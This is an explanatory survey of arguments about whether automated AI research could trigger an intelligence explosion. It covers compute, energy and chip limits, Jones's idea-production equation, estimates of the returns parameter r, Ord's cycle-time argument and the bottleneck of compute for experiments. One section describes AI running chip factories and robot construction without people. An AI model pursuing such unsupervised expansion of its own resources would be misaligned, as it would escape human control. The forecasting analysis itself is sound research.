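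| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute grows 4.2-fold a year | Compute grows 2.05-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, they offset much of the shortage, and progress slows by 28 per cent. If the shortage also leaves researchers too few chips for their experiments, and algorithmic efficiency grows half as fast as a result, at about 1.7-fold a year, progress slows by half and the step takes 5.5 years.

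If AI researchers raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, a step would take 2.3 years even with the slower supply of compute, compared with 2.7 years at the starting rates. So a shortage of new chips could slow a self-improving AI considerably and still leave it improving faster than AI does now. This calculation assumes that a thousandfold gain will keep adding the same amount of ability, which is uncertain.

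### Hossenfelder on energy and data

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would exceed human ability at nearly every task by 2027 and then improve itself explosively. He expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars.

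In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but she thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the need for energy and data. A typical power station supplies about a gigawatt, so his forecast for 2028 alone required ten new ones. He considered even 100 gigawatts feasible, with about 1,200 new natural gas wells. Hossenfelder answered that expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of everything that goes into it, and that people are slow to approve the plans and move the materials. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took years and spent $20 million just on a plan for its next collider.

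On energy, construction has so far gone faster than Hossenfelder expected. One of the largest sites, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If a site of that size doubled its power every ten months, in line with the trend since 2024, it would reach 10 gigawatts in about two years and eight months and 100 gigawatts in about five and a half years. Aschenbrenner's dates would then be wrong by only a year or two. But this assumes that a trend just over two years old will continue for several more, which Hossenfelder doubts. A single 100-gigawatt cluster would also use more electricity than all the world's AI does now.

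Cost is better evidence for her view. The Indiana site cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion. At those prices, 100 gigawatts would cost $3.2 trillion to $5 trillion, three to five times what Aschenbrenner allowed.

Hossenfelder's point about data resembles the one Reed made two years later, that much practical knowledge isn't online. She added that models need data on physical properties of objects that video doesn't show. Aschenbrenner expected robots to collect the missing data.

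### Dettmers on exhausted hardware

Hossenfelder asked how quickly anyone could build more machines. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that the machines have almost stopped getting better. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware.

He starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip must bring data to the circuits that process it, and he says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. A processor's large memory stores use the same technology as its small ones, but they are slower because the data has further to travel. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves much faster than that of moving data. He argues that engineers could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but couldn't supply them with data fast enough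 for them to be useful.

He adds that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each improvement in a model takes ten times as much compute as the last. If chips also deliver ten times as much computing per dollar between improvements, each improvement costs the same, but if chips stop improving, the cost rises from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion.

Dettmers believes that graphics chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers could add only once. One was lower precision. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to move, and 4 bits halves it again, but two more halvings would leave a single bit. He expected AI scaling to last one or two more years, and improvements in how companies connect chips into larger systems to run out in 2026 or 2027. He thinks a superintelligence would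 not help much, because the remaining work on chips and memory is slow engineering and the Transformer is already close to physically optimal.

Epoch AI's figures show chips becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. This doesn't refute his claim that gains like those from lower precision are running out, because Epoch AI measures chips by their peak specifications, which include those gains. His timetable looks weaker, because new computing capacity was still doubling about every nine months in November 2026. He also suggested that AI might have reached a plateau, but Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis eleven months later.

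His claim that the Transformer is nearly optimal is an expert's judgement, unsupported by a proof or a measured limit. Even if chips stopped improving today, companies could still buy more of them. Progress would become expensive, which would slow it long before limiting how far it could go.

### Fu on idle hardware

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), even advanced training runs, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and the figure is often below 10 per cent when models answer users. Fu also argued that existing models give an outdated picture of what hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips and had not yet produced models on the newest clusters.

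*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* makes a related criticism of forecasts, arguing that counting chips by their theoretical peak performance gives only an upper limit and that much of the computing power counted goes unused.

Using chips fully would give at most five times as much computing power for training, and perhaps 20 times as much for a system that now runs at 5 per cent. Fu's reply therefore shows that there is room for improvement even if hardware stops getting better, but this is another gain that engineers can make only once. Raising utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent would triple useful computing power. Training compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so the industry gets the same increase from about nine months of ordinary growth.

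Chips also stand idle partly because moving data takes time, as Dettmers argues. To write each token of an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic circuits wait while it does so. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. In his debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed how much moving data slows chips down. Better software can reduce that delay but not eliminate it, so some of the unused capacity Fu describes probably can't be used. AI can help improve the software, though, and Fu reports that models already write fast chip software with human guidance.

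### How AI could increase its own supply

So far, people have done the work of expanding the supply. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could take it over, and give rough odds that each would make progress accelerate by itself once AI had fully automated the work.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
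| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways of making them | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run chip factories | Years | 80% |

They put the chance at 75 per cent with the first two loops together and 90 per cent with all three. These odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The odds are highest for the slowest loop because its returns are easiest to maintain. Doubling the number of robots can double how many more they build, but research may not produce twice as many ideas with twice as many researchers.

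The software loop doesn't need new memory or a new power line, so it will probably start first. Its slow step is training a new model, although companies can often improve an existing one in much less time. Better software can also relieve a hardware shortage. For example, storing a model's parameters in half as many bits halves the memory they need.

Better chip designs let a company get more computing power from existing factories. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as are already in use would take about a year. Suppose an AI doubles the performance of every new chip. After a year, the world would have its old chips plus an equal number that are twice as good, so its total computing power would have tripled, whereas with the old design it would have doubled. Improvements to the manufacturing machines take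 longer, because companies have to build and install the new machines. AI could also design chips that need less high-bandwidth memory, but making and testing that memory would take as long as before.

The largest and slowest gains would come from building more factories. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this could increase computing power by about five orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth, and by nine more using all the sun's output. For this process to run without people, robots would have to mine and transport the materials, construct the buildings and operate the machines. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories building more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert.

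Hossenfelder pointed out that this is circular, because robots have to mine the materials for the factories, and factories have to build the robots. Human industry is just as circular, since building a steelworks takes steel, and it still grows. But it grows slowly, and a robot economy would start small. If robots could do 1 per cent of the construction work that people do now, and their number doubled every year, they would need nearly seven years to match the human workforce.

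Davidson and colleagues think the doubling could eventually become very fast. Fruit flies, and so fly brains, can double in number in about a day, which shows that physics permits rapid copying of things that compute. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible chips may take longer to make. Unlike a fly, a chip factory also depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

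Progress in one loop could also speed up the others. If better software alone produced an AI far more capable than any engineer, it might find ways to build factories in months instead of years. In another scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for chips and construction. Robots would speed up construction, but planning approval and grid connections would still depend on people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this could favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which are willing and able to expand their industry quickly.

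## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

Each improvement to an AI that designs AI makes it a better designer, but also makes the next improvement harder to find because the easy ones have already been made. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows down if the second is.

### Naam's sum

In 2014 Ramez Naam, who had argued from complexity theory that no AI would rapidly surpass humanity, gave a numerical example of the second effect. Suppose that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work, and a team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2. The AI can do two units of work where the team did one, which is enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41. Its successor would therefore be only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Naam concluded that this would not lead to runaway self-improvement.

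Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no work. The calculation also treats the team and the AI differently. A mind of level 2 takes four units of work, so the team must have worked for four periods to build it. In four periods the AI can do eight units, which is enough to build a mind of level 2.83, 41 per cent better than itself.

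Naam's second post used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, which starts with a level 1 mind that can build a level 2 mind. If every generation gets the same amount of time, the square rule gives levels of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and later generations approach 4 without reaching it. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

Gwern replies that this ceiling exists only because the calculation holds resources fixed. An AI at level 4 that works for twice as long, or on twice as many computers, can build one at level 5.66. If each AI works until it has built one twice as good, and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Under Naam's rule, then, capability grows without limit, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

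Gwern also rejects the idea of an escape velocity, because self-improvement would still matter if it stopped somewhere above the human level. This is a fair reply to Naam's conclusion that no singularity would occur, but not to his claim that an AI wouldn't surpass humanity almost instantly, which is true under the square rule.

This result depends on how quickly the work grows with N. If the work grew only in proportion to N, every doubling would take the same time, and if it grew more slowly than N, each doubling would be quicker than the last. Naam offered the square as an analogy and did not measure it. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) disagreed with Naam's forecast but compared the question to the Drake equation for intelligent life in space, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

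### Ideas that get harder to find

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He called this the complexity brake. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, endorses the idea in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He quotes a passage that supports it with patent counts, which peaked relative to population between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence because they give a better paperclip the same weight as the transistor. Patents also didn't make later inventors more intelligent, whereas a self-improving AI would use its improved abilities to make the next improvement.

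The philosopher Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so most proponents assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

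Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and forecasters expect it to level off. This is a good reason not to extend a curve to infinity. But it doesn't show that acceleration must be brief, because population growth had accelerated for a very long time before it stopped accelerating.

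His evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from several industries. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold.

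Diminishing returns to research are compatible with an intelligence explosion if the output of the research can do research. At a doubling every two years, chips improved by about 21 doublings over that period, while the 18-fold increase in effort was only about four doublings. This didn't lead to explosive growth, because better chips don't increase the number of chip designers. If each doubling in chip performance had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown much faster than the problem got harder.

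Thorstad has a stronger case against Bostrom, who assumed that an AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more powerful. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, Bostrom relied partly on hardware trends that supposedly doubled machine intelligence every 18 months. Thorstad answers that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence for fifty years, so improvement has been getting harder. He also asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for machines to have become 33 million times more intelligent in that time, a figure that assumes one doubling every two years.

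Lambert agrees that AI is already helping to build AI, but he expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction wastes much of the potential gain. One source of friction is that AI agents work best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, while developers of a leading model have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert also says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers similar hopes for automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but says it never changed his job.

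He also doubts that anyone could use thousands of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

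If 95 per cent of the work can be divided among agents, 100 agents finish the job about 17 times faster than one would, and 10,000 finish it nearly 20 times faster, which is the limit for any number of agents.

Amdahl's law limits how much can be gained from more workers, but not from faster ones. If the agents also do the sequential 5 per cent of the work and think ten times as fast as people, the maximum speedup rises from 20-fold to 200-fold. Much of the friction Lambert describes comes from people, who have to supervise the agents and decide who gets the computers. His argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people still do those jobs, and he presents it as a forecast for that period.

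### The standard model

Economists can weigh the two effects of an improvement against each other in one equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.75, doubling the number makes progress only 1.68 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

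With a constant number of human researchers, progress slows for any β above 0. Automation changes this because more efficient AI also means more researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the step in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AI does all the research, the labour available is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

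dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

On a fixed stock of chips, the percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition with the returns parameter

r = λ/β,

which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Naam's square rule corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 2, so his r is ½.

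Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who together do research 1.68 times as fast. If β is 0.5, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the first, so it arrives in about five months. If β is 1, it takes twice as much research and arrives in just over seven months. The table continues both cases and shows the borderline case between them.

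| β | r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 9th doubling | Twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 82 years |

The difference between five months and seven is small at first, but after twenty doublings the totals are three years and 82 years. In the first row, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 38 months. In reality, r would have to fall below 1 before then, as software approached its physical limits.

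The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, but not its initial speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

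That calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. If the calculation is even roughly right, full automation could bring a burst of fast progress even with r below 1. The burst would fade as ideas got harder to find, but AI might improve a great deal before then, so a low r offers less protection than it seems to.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency has doubled by the number of times research effort has doubled. If efficiency doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5. For computer chips, performance doubled 21 times while effort doubled four times, which gives an r of about 5. Chan and colleagues warn against applying such figures to a software explosion, because the figures include spending on equipment as well as labour. In a software explosion only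 the labour would grow, and the r for labour alone would be lower.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected measurements of how quickly AI has become more efficient. The time it took to halve the computing power needed for training ranged from 25 days for programs that play the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. For language models they estimated about six months, and they concluded that efficiency had probably been growing faster than research effort. They also cited a survey of algorithms in general over several decades, in which nearly half of algorithm families hardly improved.

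The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares some of these with other published estimates, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on chess programs.

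| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. For the third subfield that Ho and Whitfill studied, the range is 0.38 to 2.71. Language models are the most relevant field because companies are using them to automate research. But Ho and Whitfill describe the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize", and call for experiments to replace guesses based on history.

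Chan and colleagues average the central values for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If these values held, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't exceed 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The same r of about 1.39 is compatible with lower values of both exponents. With a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, and with a λ of 0.5, about 44. So with a good estimate of r, we would know whether progress will accelerate, but we would also need λ to know how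 soon.

Several problems with the data make r uncertain. One is that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. A narrow definition of the field misses outsiders whose ideas the insiders used, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. These errors matter only if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed, which it probably did in a field as fashionable as AI.

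Efficiency is even harder to measure. The available estimates of r use the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the computing power needed to *run* it. Training gains can also produce a better model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. If a thousand mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, improvements in quality may count for much more than the estimates assume, and r would be higher. Most estimates also leave out gains from the later stages of training and from the tools that models use, and including them would raise r.

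The main reason to expect a lower r is that the supply of chips grew rapidly throughout the period researchers have studied. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older language model designs to find the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help large models more than small ones accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold, or 9 per cent a year, that did not depend on scale. Combined with the growth in research staff that Tadepalli uses, that rate would imply an r of about 0.1.

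This is too pessimistic as a forecast for a company with a large, fixed stock of chips. Such a company could still benefit from a new method that works only at large scale, because it already operates at that scale. But its existing methods would no longer gain value each year from growth in its models. The true figure for fixed chips probably lies between 0.1 and the published estimates, a wide range that includes 1.

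Economists have also tested Jones's equation mostly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues concede that the equation may not hold when a research workforce grows many times larger within months. Together, the estimates make acceleration plausible but don't establish it.

### Why infinity needs ever-shorter cycles

In Jones's equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date, which a graph shows as a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, because growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date.

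Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition, but the two values usually differ. In the first row of the table of doublings, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

One of Ord's examples replaces the power of A with a slightly slower-growing function, so that dA/dt = A × log A. Efficiency then grows as an exponential of an exponential, but never reaches infinity. Ord admits that few equations fall between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. His more important point is that improvement is continuous in Jones's equation, so each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next. Real developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with its successor.

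On the earlier curve, capability starts at 1, grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square and becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that the developers can use their improvements only at the end of each cycle.

| Length of a cycle | Capability after one year |
|---|---|
| No delay | Infinite |
| One month | 6.9 |
| Three months | 3.7 |

The three-month version still grows faster than any exponential. It reaches about 3,200 after two years and 10⁴⁷ after three, so it soon becomes as unrealistic as the original, but it is never infinite. Ord proves that growth stays finite whenever cycles have a minimum length, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

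An asymptote therefore requires the time per cycle to approach zero quickly enough that the total time is finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They now think twice as fast, so they make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

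The asymptote depends on how quickly the cycles shorten, not on how much each one adds. If cycle times shrink as fast as Solomonoff's, even a constant gain of one unit per cycle reaches infinity in a finite time. If the cycles instead take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote however much each cycle adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per cycle of self-improvement can approach zero. A successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training time, but they don't suggest it could do so forever.

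If each cycle improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects progress to go through four phases. It is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as automation shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. On this account, the minimum cycle time limits the speed of self-improvement well before anything limits how capable AI can become.

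An explosion could still be fast without an asymptote. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after that, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster and progress never accelerated again, since society would have to absorb a decade of change every year.

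Ord's analysis also weakens the case for treating r as a test. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future path of improvement, so nobody can establish it from a few years of data. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration for as long as r stays above 1, but r could fall later. He suggests that AI companies should report how long their cycles take, which is easier to measure than r.

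Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale, as it did for Hutter's chess scores. Chess progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Lambert's forecast that AI progress will look more linear than exponential is hard to test because he doesn't say what he would measure. An asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a given date, so does its logarithm.

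### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Jones's equation accounts for the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

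Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI can do on them with a given amount of computing power. A self-sustaining software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes extremely cheap, but the tasks that AI can't do still limit how fast research can go. For example, if people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing else can substitute for it, research can never go more than ten times as fast. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run any more AI researchers, so it has to spread the same number over more kinds of work.

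Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that r is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. To allow for uncertainty in the data, he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. The r for efficiency was above 1 in 56 per cent of them, the r for capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws.

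This result is surprising because Lambert and many other skeptics worry most about skills that AI lacks, such as judgement about which research is worth doing. Tadepalli's model may understate that worry because it assumes that AI takes over longer and longer tasks at a steady rate, and that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty. Choosing a promising line of research might take an expert ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

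The model could also be too pessimistic. It assumes AI never takes over the last human tasks, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation. And if AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task.

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together. But the model includes only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not the computing power for their experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

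## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments stops the loop

Researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether a change will improve a model, so they usually train one model with the change and one without, and compare the results. This takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released.

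Suppose a company has a million chips for experiments, and a useful test occupies 100 of them for a day. The company can run 10,000 tests a day. If it has 1,000 researchers, each can run ten tests a day, which is probably more than they can think up. A million AI researchers could each run only one test every 100 days. They would spend most of their time waiting for chips, like the pilots in Amodei's air force once the planes run out. AI researchers also run on chips, so each one added leaves fewer chips for tests.

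### A cap on the pace of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. Each equals 1 at today's level. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0.

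Now hold K at 1 and add researchers without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so labour drops out of the equation and leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32, which Davidson rounds to about 30. Adding researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches the cap for different values of ρ, with equal weights throughout.

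| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Skeptics take their values of ρ from the rest of the economy. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI post that uses an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4. The post concludes that a software explosion would end before algorithms became even ten times as efficient. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, giving caps between about 2 and 100.

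Even if the pace of research is capped, algorithms can become much more efficient before research slows to today's pace. Suppose research starts at 32 times today's pace and slows by half each time efficiency doubles, because ideas get harder to find. It returns to today's pace after five doublings, when algorithms are 32 times as efficient. If each doubling slows research by only 29 per cent, it returns to today's pace after ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold. If research is capped at 5.7 times today's pace and slows by half with each doubling, the gain is less than sixfold, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion.

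In this equation, α is the initial share of research spending that goes to compute. Davidson sets it to one half, giving compute and labour equal weight, and calls this choice less important than ρ, but it changes the cap a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an α of about two-thirds. With a ρ of −0.2, raising α from one half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 32 to 7.6.

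A ρ of 0 removes the cap, but with an α of two-thirds, one per cent more labour still adds only a third of a per cent to research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut r, the returns parameter, to a third of its estimated value. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and progress with a fixed stock of chips would slow down instead of accelerating. But Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0. The disagreement depends partly on whether better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

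### Four companies and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute, using data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices.

They measured substitution with σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. A σ above 1 means compute and employees are substitutes, and a σ below 1 means they are complements. If a tenfold rise in relative wages leads a company to use 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

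Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation two ways. The raw-compute version counts arithmetic operations. The frontier-experiments version counts how many times the company's research chips could train a model the size of its largest ones, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
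| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A software explosion looks possible in the raw-compute version, where labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the frontier-experiments version they are close to perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is −0.10 in that version. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

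The two versions give opposite answers because the price of compute falls in one and rises in the other, while the spending is the same. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. A full-size run then costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If we count operations, that share grew as compute got cheaper, as we would expect if compute could replace people. If we count full-size runs, it grew as compute got more expensive, as we would expect if the company couldn't do without those runs.

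There are reasons to doubt both versions. If the raw-compute version were right, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The last row of the table also weakens this version, because a σ of 0.89 makes labour and compute mild complements, with a cap of roughly 300 at equal weights. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

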